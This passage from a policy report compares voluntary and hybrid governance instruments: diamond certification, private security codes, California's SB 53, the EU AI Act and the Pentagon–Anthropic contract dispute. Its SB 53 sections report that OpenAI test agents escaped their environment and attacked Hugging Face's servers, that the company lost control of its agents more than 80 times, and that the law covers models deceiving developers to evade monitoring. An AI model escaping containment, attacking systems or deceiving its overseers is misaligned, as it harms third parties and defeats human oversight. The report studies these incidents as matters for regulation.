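3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

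Trump signed the accord, but it gives the US government no task in any of these layers. It is also national rather than international, because only one government is involved, so it is a hybrid instrument only in a loose sense.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no way to enforce it. A company that broke it would risk its reputation and perhaps the president's goodwill. The accord requires outside assessment, but Trump told reporters that it was "very hard" for an outsider to examine such complex models.

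Reactions were divided. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on technology and society, said that only robust legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the commitment "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, but said it left other questions unanswered.

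The accord originally had no dates. In December the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force, which the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company is to do | By when |
| --- | --- |
| Set up its own safety team | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
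| Publish a dated roadmap for its technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| "Aim to" convene independent directors to check compliance | End of January 2027 |

LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes the deadlines as binding but says the consequences, if any, of missing one are unknown. Stan calls the pledges voluntary and notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Even so, the duty to hire an auditor by 31 December is more specific than any in the Paris Declaration.

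Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor argues that the White House accord needs rules for auditors, partly because careless firms can undercut careful ones. Both sell audits and could gain from rules that favour established firms, but they have a point. ICoCA approves the bodies that audit private security firms and recognises the standards they use, while an AI company under the accord can choose its auditor and agree with it on what counts as a good audit.

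### Principles without signatories

The Dumfries House Principles began with a meeting that King Charles held for AI leaders at a Scottish estate in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that organises private discussions on international affairs, developed the text in confidential talks and published it on 4 December.

LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories of the Dumfries House Principles on AI. But the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says only that people from these companies and Amazon took part in the work. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the principles have no list of signatories and no enforcement mechanism. It is therefore safer to say that the companies helped write the principles than that they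 signed them.

The ten principles are broad. According to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), they require that AI be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and that humans always stay in control. *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they also call for caution at the frontier and a fair sharing of benefits and burdens. The foundation says it does not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. The principles are not a hybrid instrument, because no government signed them and no company accepted a duty in its own name.

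These declarations may still be useful to British diplomacy. In January 2027 the United Kingdom takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes China and the United States. ABC News reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group's leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at their summit in Manchester.

### The four texts compared with Seoul

| Text | Companies | Who is to check | What follows a breach |
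| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Delhi commitments | Leading frontier developers and Indian companies | The companies publish their own findings | No penalty; the commitments are voluntary |
| White House Joint Commitment | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | An internal team, a hired auditor and a board committee | No penalty announced |
| Paris Declaration | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Synthesia | National authorities, and outside evaluators where appropriate | No penalty in the text; national law may supply one |
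| Dumfries House Principles | No signatories | Nobody | Nothing |

The Paris Declaration says the Seoul commitments helped lay its groundwork, and it repeats their basic duty to assess the risks of frontier models. The White House accord also repeats this duty and requires monitoring during both training and deployment.

Both texts go further than the Seoul commitments on outside scrutiny. Under the Seoul text, companies only had to explain what role outsiders played, if any. The White House signatories must hire an auditor, and the Paris signatories agreed to publish evaluation results in a common format, which would make it easier to compare companies. The White House accord also makes Seoul's general promise to assign staff and money more specific by calling for a named team and a board committee. The Paris text covers incident reporting and channels for whistleblowers, which were not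 among Seoul's eight numbered commitments.

Neither the Paris nor the White House text repeats the most demanding Seoul promises, which were to set risk thresholds in advance and to withhold a model that the company cannot make safe enough. The Paris duty to build shutdown mechanisms is only a partial substitute, since a company can comply without ever using them. Neither text repeats the duty to publish a safety framework, though the roadmaps due on 31 December may contain some of the same information. Mistral, which the Future of Life Institute criticised in 2026 for lacking a full framework, could sign the Paris Declaration without promising to write one.

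Fewer leading developers are making the same promises. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Paris and White House texts. Eleven of the 20 Seoul signatories signed neither, including Amazon, Samsung and all three Chinese developers (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI).

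## National laws that give the commitments legal force

The Paris Declaration leaves penalties to national law, and older hybrid instruments show how legislatures can supply them. Customs officers can turn away goods that lack the international certificate. A statute can require companies to accept an international code, replace a loose pledge with a precise duty, or make each company publish its own policy and penalise any that break theirs. These techniques differ mainly in who writes the rule, which affects how easily a company can avoid it.

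### Diamonds: no certificate, no import

The US Clean Diamond Trade Act of April 2003 directs the president to ban the import and export of any rough diamond that has not passed through Kimberley controls. Importers need a valid certificate and a sealed container, and must keep records for five years. Customs officers can seize a parcel that breaks the rules. As enacted, the act set civil penalties of up to $10,000. Deliberate violations carried fines of up to $50,000 and, for individuals, up to ten years in prison.

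In June 2005, officers seized about 1,170 carats of rough diamonds at Kennedy Airport, and federal prosecutors later asked a New York court to order them forfeited. A forfeiture suit is brought against the stones, so the government can win without convicting anyone. But it still has to find the stones, and in 2006 Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, reported that officials did not regularly inspect rough diamond shipments.

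EU Regulation 2368/2002 applies directly in every member state. It bans imports of rough diamonds unless a Kimberley participant has validated the certificate, the seals are unbroken and the certificate clearly identifies the consignment. The authorities detain shipments that do not meet these conditions. Each member state sets its own penalties, which must be heavy enough to stop offenders from profiting.

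National laws implementing the Kimberley Process let customs officers enforce a scheme that has no courts of its own. But these laws also adopt the scheme's narrow definition of a conflict diamond, so the EU and the United States needed separate sanctions to keep out Russian diamonds.

### Security firms: a compulsory code

Switzerland's Federal Act on Private Security Services provided Abroad, in force since September 2015, requires companies to accept the International Code of Conduct before they work abroad. They must also declare each planned service to the foreign ministry, which can forbid it, and wait for a response. The act bans direct participation in hostilities abroad and any service that a company should expect a client to use for serious human rights violations. Breaking either ban is punishable by up to three years in prison.

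In the best-known case, in 2019, the ministry ordered the aircraft maker Pilatus to stop providing support services in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and reported the company to prosecutors for failing to declare them. Pilatus appealed, and the government later revised the act's ordinance to clarify which support services the act covers. The case shows that the ministry was willing to use its powers against a major Swiss employer, but it did not involve armed guards and offers little evidence on whether making the Code compulsory changes how guards behave.

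### Terrorist content: one hour to remove it

The Christchurch Call asks platforms only to take "measures", but EU Regulation 2021/784 requires them to remove material, or block access to it throughout the EU, within one hour of receiving a removal order from a national authority. The rule covers any hosting service offered in the EU, wherever the company is based and whether or not it supports the Call.

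The regulation took effect on 7 June 2022, 24 days after the Buffalo attack. Its one-hour deadline starts only when a European authority sends a company an order. If the regulation had applied at the time of the attack and an authority had sent Facebook an order about one of the posts that stayed up for as long as nine hours, Facebook would have missed the deadline by up to eight hours.

Each member state sets its own penalties, but these must include fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover for systematic or persistent failure to obey orders. The European Commission counted at least 349 orders by the end of 2023 and found that platforms had nearly always complied in time. After repeated orders, a regulator can also declare that a platform is exposed to terrorist content and must take further precautions. Ireland's media regulator made such findings about TikTok, X and Meta in late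 2024.

A one-hour deadline encourages platforms to remove material before reviewing it carefully. To limit wrongful removals, the regulation exempts journalism, research and art, and lets platforms and users challenge orders in court. It also requires platforms that learn of terrorist content involving an imminent threat to life to tell the authorities promptly, a question the Call left open. But the regulation applies to material that users make available to the public, so it probably would not cover an attacker's private conversation with a chatbot.

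### AI: California holds developers to their own policies

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The duty applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The act turned a voluntary practice into law. Its findings state that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported enough.

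A framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased models and risks from internal use. The act does not set the thresholds or require a company to withhold a dangerous model. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident of certain kinds, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

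Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a violation, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A bill analysis for the California Legislature lists changes that cut the maximum from $10 million, limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and made companies' assessments of risks from internal use confidential.

The act also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General or federal authorities. A risk assessor at OpenAI in San Francisco could therefore sue if dismissed for such a report, a protection the Paris Declaration could hardly provide. A late change removed the same protection for contractors.

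The best argument for this technique is speed, because a company can update its tests without waiting for a legislature. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But the law then depends on what the company chose to write, which was the subject of the first public dispute.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

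In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model that it rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards at that level, against dangers such as a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project accused the company of releasing the model without those safeguards, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

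OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that this model could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report released with the model. It also admitted it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

A lawyer at the campaign group Encode did not find the wording ambiguous. OpenAI may have sincerely believed its interpretation, but there is a strong case for having someone independent interpret the rule, because the company wrote it, explained its meaning when it released the model, and judged whether the model met the condition. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

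### The Hugging Face breach and SB 53

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face's servers for about two and a half days. Mission Local reported that 700 agents joined the attack. OpenAI disclosed the breach itself. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

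The reason is the act's definition of a critical safety incident. Two of its four categories require death or bodily injury, and another requires harm from a catastrophic risk. LawAI, a legal research group, concluded that only the remaining category might fit the breach. That category covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. LawAI thought it unclear whether the breach met all those conditions.

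California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but not under SB 53. The caption of the Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform*, goes through the claims and lists none under SB 53.

The complaint accuses OpenAI of failing "to comply with its own internal policies", which sounds like the kind of conduct SB 53 was written for, but internal policies are not necessarily part of a published framework. The older laws also offer remedies that SB 53 does not. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from them, and pay $2,500 per violation of the Unfair Competition Law.

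An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026) that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published. The court has not yet decided whether the state's allegations are true.

### Liability for false claims about a commitment

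A company that lies about keeping a voluntary promise can face legal consequences under the law on deception rather than under the pledge itself. SB 53, for example, forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it. It also forbids large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their frameworks. The act exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances.

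California's general law on unfair competition is older and broader. In 1998 an activist, Marc Kasky, used it and the state's false advertising law to sue Nike over its public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The state's supreme court ruled in 2002 that such statements could be commercial speech, which has less constitutional protection than political speech. Nike settled the following year for $1.5 million. The ruling matters for AI pledges because Nike made many of the statements in letters and press releases, not in shoe advertisements.

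In 2004 California voters restricted private suits under the Unfair Competition Law to people who had lost money or property. Four non-profits must now meet that requirement in a suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks a court to restrain the companies. It quotes their warnings about catastrophe and argues that they have no realistic plan to prevent harm.

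Other states have deception laws too. PPC Land (2026) reported that Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 over the risks of ChatGPT and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation.

Deception law works best against definite claims. "Outside experts tested this model" is either true or false, whereas a court would struggle to say whether "we take safety seriously" was a lie. The law also does little about a company that has promised nothing.

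### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a tougher bill than California's SB 53. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a rule similar to the promise to halt in the Seoul commitments. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's law. Illinois enacted a similar law in mid-2026, according to KPMG (2026).

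The EU's AI Act sets the main duties itself. Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must test them, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still obey the act and show by other means that they do.

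| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main duty | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay; the code sets deadlines by type of harm |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |
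| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; power to fine since August 2026 |

The EU code preserves more of the Seoul text than either state law does. Its signatories must decide in advance what level of systemic risk is acceptable, and may go ahead with a model only if its risks are within that level.

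### One broken promise under three sets of rules

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion has signed the Seoul commitments and the EU code. Its framework promises that outside experts will test the safeguards on any model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A new model reaches that threshold, a competitor is about to release a similar one, and the company releases its model in California and Europe without the tests.

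Under the Seoul text alone, a company that breaks its commitments faces no consequences unless someone notices. METR or The Midas Project could publicize the breach, but nobody could rule on it or remove the company from the list of signatories.

Under SB 53, the company has broken the law by failing to follow its own framework. The report it must publish with the model has to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. Admitting that there were none would give the Attorney General evidence, while falsely claiming that there were some would be another violation. But a $1 million penalty is only 0.01 per cent of the company's revenue, and SB 53's penalty section does not provide for withdrawing the model. The state would have to seek a withdrawal order under another law, as it did over Hugging Face.

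The company could also have changed its framework before the release. SB 53 allows this if the company publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the public might learn of the change only after the model was on sale.

The company's own promise matters less under EU law, because the Commission would ask whether the company had adequately assessed and reduced the model's risks. The code calls for independent outside evaluation, with some exceptions, so skipping it would be evidence of a breach. Deleting the promise from the framework would not remove the duty. The Commission could demand documents, test the model, require changes or restrict its sale. The maximum fine would be $300 million, 300 times the Californian penalty for one violation. All of this depends on regulators using their powers to fine, which they have had only since August.

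### Where the laws are weak

Swiss law is the easiest of these laws to escape because it covers only companies that operate from Switzerland or control security firms from there. A firm can avoid it by moving its headquarters and management to a less demanding country. Diamond traders cannot avoid the certificate rules by moving while they sell to American or European buyers, because those rules apply at the border. The EU's rules on terrorist content and AI likewise apply to companies with customers in the EU, wherever the companies are based.

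SB 53 does not mention where a developer has its headquarters, so a company that sells its models in California would not obviously escape the law by moving to Texas. OpenAI (2025) warned the state against driving startups away with liability rules, but the final act exempts companies below the revenue threshold from the duty to publish a framework. The drawback is that Seoul signatories that never published a framework, such as Inflection AI, need not publish one in California if their revenue is below the threshold.

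Enforcement also requires staff who can understand the evidence. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that the Attorney General planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Their expertise helps only if the company hands over its records. The state says in its complaint that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

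Laws like SB 53 also give companies a reason to write vaguer policies, since a promise to use "appropriate" tests can rarely be the basis of a penalty, unlike a promise to use three named tests. OpenAI benefited from its own ambiguity in the Codex dispute, intentionally or not. The state could address this by requiring more detail, which would make breaches easier to prove but bring the law closer to the fixed technical rules it was meant to avoid. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) treats the level of detail as one of the main choices California still faces.

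In August 2026, after the breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A year earlier, it had asked the state to treat companies that signed the EU code as compliant. Legislators did not adopt that proposal, but they did let the emergency office accept equivalent federal rules on incident reports.

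The federal government could undo much of this. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes it as actively opposed to state regulation of frontier AI. Congress rejected an early proposal to ban state AI rules, and 36 state attorneys general later opposed a similar provision in a defence bill, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, from the California Attorney General's Office. KPMG warns that Executive Order 14365 could lead to challenges to some state laws. Only Congress or a court can override a state law, but the order can direct federal lawyers to challenge one. SB 53 already gives way to any federal law that overrides it, and to federal contracts with developers where the terms strictly conflict.

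Companies can challenge state laws as well. Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta* describes xAI's constitutional challenge to another California act, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. If xAI won on the ground that the state cannot compel such disclosures, developers could try the same argument against the duty to publish a safety framework.

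## Government contracts as a means of enforcement

A government can impose a code on the companies it buys services from without passing a new law. It makes compliance a condition of bidding and a term of the contract, so a company that breaks the code also breaches the contract. Other clauses give officials access to the company's records and staff. If the company falls short, the government can cut its fees, end the contract or reject its next bid.

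This works only on companies that want the government's business. Private security is the main example because governments are among the industry's largest customers.

### The Pentagon's clause

The US Defense Department puts a standard clause into contracts for guards in war zones and certain other military operations abroad. Under *Defense Contractors Performing Private Security Functions Outside the United States* (2023), a company must "comply with" PSC.1 or ISO 18788, the management standards that ICoCA also recognises. PSC.1 was the only option until June 2016, when a Pentagon rule accepting the ISO standard took effect, according to the Federal Register (2016).

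The company must report when its guards fire a weapon, come under attack or use non-lethal measures against an apparent threat, and when its staff kill or injure someone. It must then give investigators the relevant information and access to the guards involved. ICoCA's Code also requires an incident report, but the clause gives the customer a right to ask questions as well.

Officials can order the company to replace a guard at its own expense. They must record a failure to comply in databases that other officials consult before awarding contracts, and they can reduce performance fees or recover fees already paid. The Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplements* explains that these remedies add to the usual ones, such as termination for default. US officials can also debar a company from all federal contracts, usually for up to three years. A serious breach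 of contract can justify debarment, but suspension from ICoCA is not a listed ground.

The company must include the same terms in its subcontracts for such work. It also cannot excuse its own failure by saying officials neglected to supervise it.

The clause is still in force. The Trump administration told officials to remove procurement rules that were neither required by statute nor essential, but the Department of War's (formerly the Defense Department's) *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 25* (2026) still instructs contracting officers to use the clause. The memorandum took effect on 17 February.

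### A bidder for an embassy guard contract

The Pentagon asks contractors to conform to a standard, and the State Department also asks them to be members of ICoCA. The State Department's security bureau said in 2013 that it "anticipates" requiring membership if enough of the industry joined, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *State Department to Incorporate International Code of Conduct*. The requirement appears in the U.S. Department of State's *Worldwide Protective Services III (WPS III)* (2020), the call for bids for the current contracts to guard American diplomats in dangerous places.

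An American company that wants one of these contracts must show recent experience of armed protection abroad, including a contract worth at least $10 million a year. It also needs a top-secret security clearance and must confirm in writing that it complies with PSC.1. GardaWorld Federal Services, which holds one of the contracts, has a PSC.1 certificate from the auditing firm Intertek (2024) that specifically covers its work for this State Department programme.

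If the company wins, it has 60 days to obtain a letter from ICoCA confirming that it is a full or transitional member "in good standing". Nobody can start work without the letter. Suspended companies do not qualify, nor do ICoCA's affiliates, which made up about two-fifths of its companies in late 2025.

The contracts run for one year, with nine one-year extensions that the State Department can grant or refuse as it likes. Together they have a ceiling of $15 billion. Seven companies held the previous round of contracts, and an equal share for each of seven would be about $2.1 billion over ten years, although the ceiling is not a promise to spend that much. What a suspension would cost the company depends on when it happens and who the customer is:

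| Situation when ICoCA suspends the company | What the company stands to lose |
| --- | --- |
| It has won but has no letter yet | All work under the contract, until ICoCA reinstates it |
| It is already guarding an embassy | Future assignments or the next extension, if officials choose to act |
| It wants to work as another firm's subcontractor | The subcontract, because security subcontractors must also be in good standing |
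| It guards a Pentagon site | Nothing automatic, as long as it still meets PSC.1 or ISO 18788 |

The call for bids does not provide for automatic termination of the contract if ICoCA suspends a company after work has begun. ICoCA can therefore remove a company's qualification, but the State Department decides whether the company loses money as a result.

The State Department also has inspection rights. GardaWorld Federal Services (2023) lists an audit and records clause in its contract, along with limits on hiring subcontractors that the government has debarred. But the audit clause mainly concerns costs and prices, so it is of limited use for monitoring how guards treat people at a checkpoint. To monitor conduct, the department relies more on its own agents, who supervise the guards. Contractors must also complete 164 hours of approved training before they deploy, according to ICoCA.

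### Swiss, British and UN buyers

Article 31 of the Swiss Confederation's *Federal Act of 27 September 2013 on Private Security Services provided Abroad* (2013) requires a federal authority to "ascertain", before it signs a contract, that the company adheres to the Code and complies with it. But the evidence the act mentions includes experience, references or membership of a professional association, none of which proves much about how guards behave. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs has published a standard contract, the *FDFA Model Contract*, so that each office doesn't have to draft its own terms.

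British ministers said in 2010 that they would use the government's position as a major customer to raise standards. In December 2012 they adopted PSC.1 as the standard for British companies that provide security on land in dangerous places abroad. They left certification voluntary and relied on customers to demand it.

The United Nations allows its offices to hire armed private guards only as a last resort, when none of the host government, other member states or the UN's own staff can protect them. Its 2012 guidelines restrict bidding to companies that belong to the Code and have at least five years' experience. ICoCA did not exist until the following year, so at first a company could meet the membership condition just by signing the Code.

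### What auditors and investigators found

American investigators have repeatedly found that officials failed to use the powers their contracts gave them. In 2010 the Senate Armed Services Committee found that the security firm ArmorGroup had got its guards for Shindand air base in Afghanistan from two warlords it called Mr White and Mr Pink. ArmorGroup was a subcontractor to a construction company that the Air Force had hired. The committee also found that security companies across Afghanistan had often failed to vet or train their men, and that officials had supervised the companies poorly.

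That same year, a House subcommittee reported in *Warlord, Inc.* that trucking companies working for the US military were paying local strongmen to protect their convoys. The Pentagon knew little about these subcontractors, who were paid with its money.

In 2014 the State Department's inspector general examined how six companies vetted local guards for American diplomatic posts. None had carried out every check its contract required, and the department's security officers had not made sure the checks were done.

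ICoCA and the certification standards have not solved this problem. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that the Pentagon could not readily identify all its private security contracts and personnel. If officials don't know which contracts involve guards, they can't tell whether each contract contains the clause or each company meets the standard.

### Has a company lost a contract over the Code?

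No public case shows a government cancelling a contract because a company broke the Code or because ICoCA suspended it. The closest example comes from an ICoCA case study of the State Department's rule. According to the study, Torres International, International Development Solutions, Global Integrated Security and DynCorp International held protective contracts from 2010 but did not win new ones in the next round because they were not ICoCA members.

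The case study gives no evidence that membership, rather than price or quality, decided which companies won contracts. International Development Solutions may have had no reason to bid separately, because Blackwater's successor, which had a stake in it, merged with Triple Canopy in 2014. ICoCA also reports that some of the winners were not members when they received their contracts. Two of them, Acuity and Sallyport, have been certified since 2022, but the current contracts began in December 2021. This doesn't prove that officials waived the rule, because the companies may have done no work until they had their letters. ICoCA thinks these companies probably joined to satisfy their contracts. That is plausible, and it is better evidence of the rule's influence than the four supposed losses.

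Companies lost contracts over their guards' conduct before ICoCA existed. Blackwater lost its work in Baghdad in 2009 after Iraq refused it a licence. Triple Canopy took over and hired many of the same guards, so the change of contractor punished Blackwater more than its guards.

The State Department began warning ArmorGroup in 2007 about faults in how it guarded the American embassy in Kabul, yet renewed its contract twice. The department decided to replace the company only after photographs of guards' drunken parties became public in September 2009. The replacement was not ready in time, and ArmorGroup was still guarding the embassy in 2011.

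### When a buyer has leverage

The Kabul case suggests why governments often get less from their purchasing power than their contracts seem to allow. A threat to end a contract is credible only if another supplier can take over, and an embassy in a war zone cannot go without guards for a month. Common standards help because a buyer can replace one certified company with another faster than it can train a new one.

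The buyer must also be too important for the company to lose. Few customers for armed protection are as important as the State Department, so a company that specialises in this work has good reason to accept the department's terms. A mining company with one site in Tanzania has much less influence over a large security group.

Finally, enforcement works only if the government buying the service wants the company to comply. Officials who urgently need guards may prefer not to discover problems, and may renew a contract even after discovering them, as happened with ArmorGroup. A contract also gives the government no reason to enforce rules that limit its own conduct.

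### The Pentagon and Anthropic

That last problem was central to a 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose AI model Claude the Pentagon had used since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department in January to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused.

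Anthropic had set these restrictions itself, not under the Seoul commitments, so the Pentagon was not asking it to break an international promise. But the Pentagon was using its purchasing power to make the company drop a limit on how people use its model, the opposite of what the State Department does with security firms.

The government did much more than change suppliers. Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered the company's products removed within 180 days. The department also cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, according to an April court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026). President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the administration barred defence contractors from doing any business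 with the company, even on work unrelated to the military.

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, and the courts reached different conclusions about them. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the government-wide ban, the order to contractors, and the designation under one of the two laws. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. Her order calls the government's record justifying its actions "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

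On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain under the other law, a 2018 statute on procurement security. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in November that the full court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

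The Pentagon has a reasonable argument as a customer. Thayer (2026), in the America First Policy Institute statement *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses. Anthropic replies that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. A buyer who dislikes such terms can go elsewhere, but whether it may also damage the supplier's other business is a harder question. Anthropic told the appeals court that the ruling leaves companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

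Frontier AI also fits the other two conditions less well than guarding does. The Pentagon was not important enough to Anthropic to make it give way, since the company sells to many businesses and consumers. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars, but much of the threat came from measures that reached beyond the Pentagon's purchases. In April the appeals court had described the financial risk as "relatively contained", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Other developers sell comparable substitutes, but the 180-day deadline suggests the Pentagon expected removing Claude from its systems to take months.

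A government that wanted stricter safety could adapt the Pentagon's guard clause to AI. It could buy only from developers with a published safety framework, and require them to report serious incidents and to give its investigators access to their staff. The governments that signed the Paris Declaration could do this without new legislation. Most are small customers for an American developer, though, and would have more influence if they bought together.

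The US government has more purchasing power, but its officials disagree about how to use it. In early September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist of Anthropic despite comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). On 29 September, four days after the appeals court's ruling, Trump signed the White House safety accord with Anthropic and five other companies. The White House could give that accord some force by making compliance a condition of federal contracts.

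## Why companies join, stay out or quit

Many companies sign international commitments although no law or customer requires it. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, explain this by treating a voluntary programme as a club. Members pay to meet its rules and in return get something outsiders lack, usually the right to use the club's good name. One member's use of the name doesn't use it up for the others.

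One example is ISO 14001, a standard for how a factory manages its effect on the environment. Setting up the required system and paying an outsider to audit it cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per site, and the audit might uncover violations that a regulator would then punish. A factory could clean up without joining and avoid the audit. But customers and neighbours can't see most of what happens inside it, so they treat the certificate as a sign of good management. The certificate no longer sets a factory apart if every factory has one.

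### Five motives

A good name is only one reason to join.

| Motive | Example | What could make the company leave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to customers | The State Department wants ICoCA members to guard its diplomats | Customers drop the requirement |
| Avoiding stricter law | OpenAI asked California to treat companies that signed the EU's AI code as compliant | Legislators pass the law anyway |
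| Reputation | One factory flew an ISO 14001 flag | Nobody notices, or another member's scandal spoils the name |
| Shared technical help | Platforms exchange hashes of terrorist videos | Outsiders can get the same tools |
| Conviction | Anthropic published a safety framework eight months before the Seoul summit | Its leaders change their minds |

Companies usually have several motives at once, and in public they tend to stress conviction. One way to separate the motives is to ask what a company would have done without the club. Potoski and Prakash credit a club only with improvements that its members would not have made otherwise. Anthropic already had a framework before Seoul, but it could still gain from the commitments if its rivals made the same promises.

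Companies that join an instrument to avoid stricter law may still end up facing it. The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

### What audits do to membership

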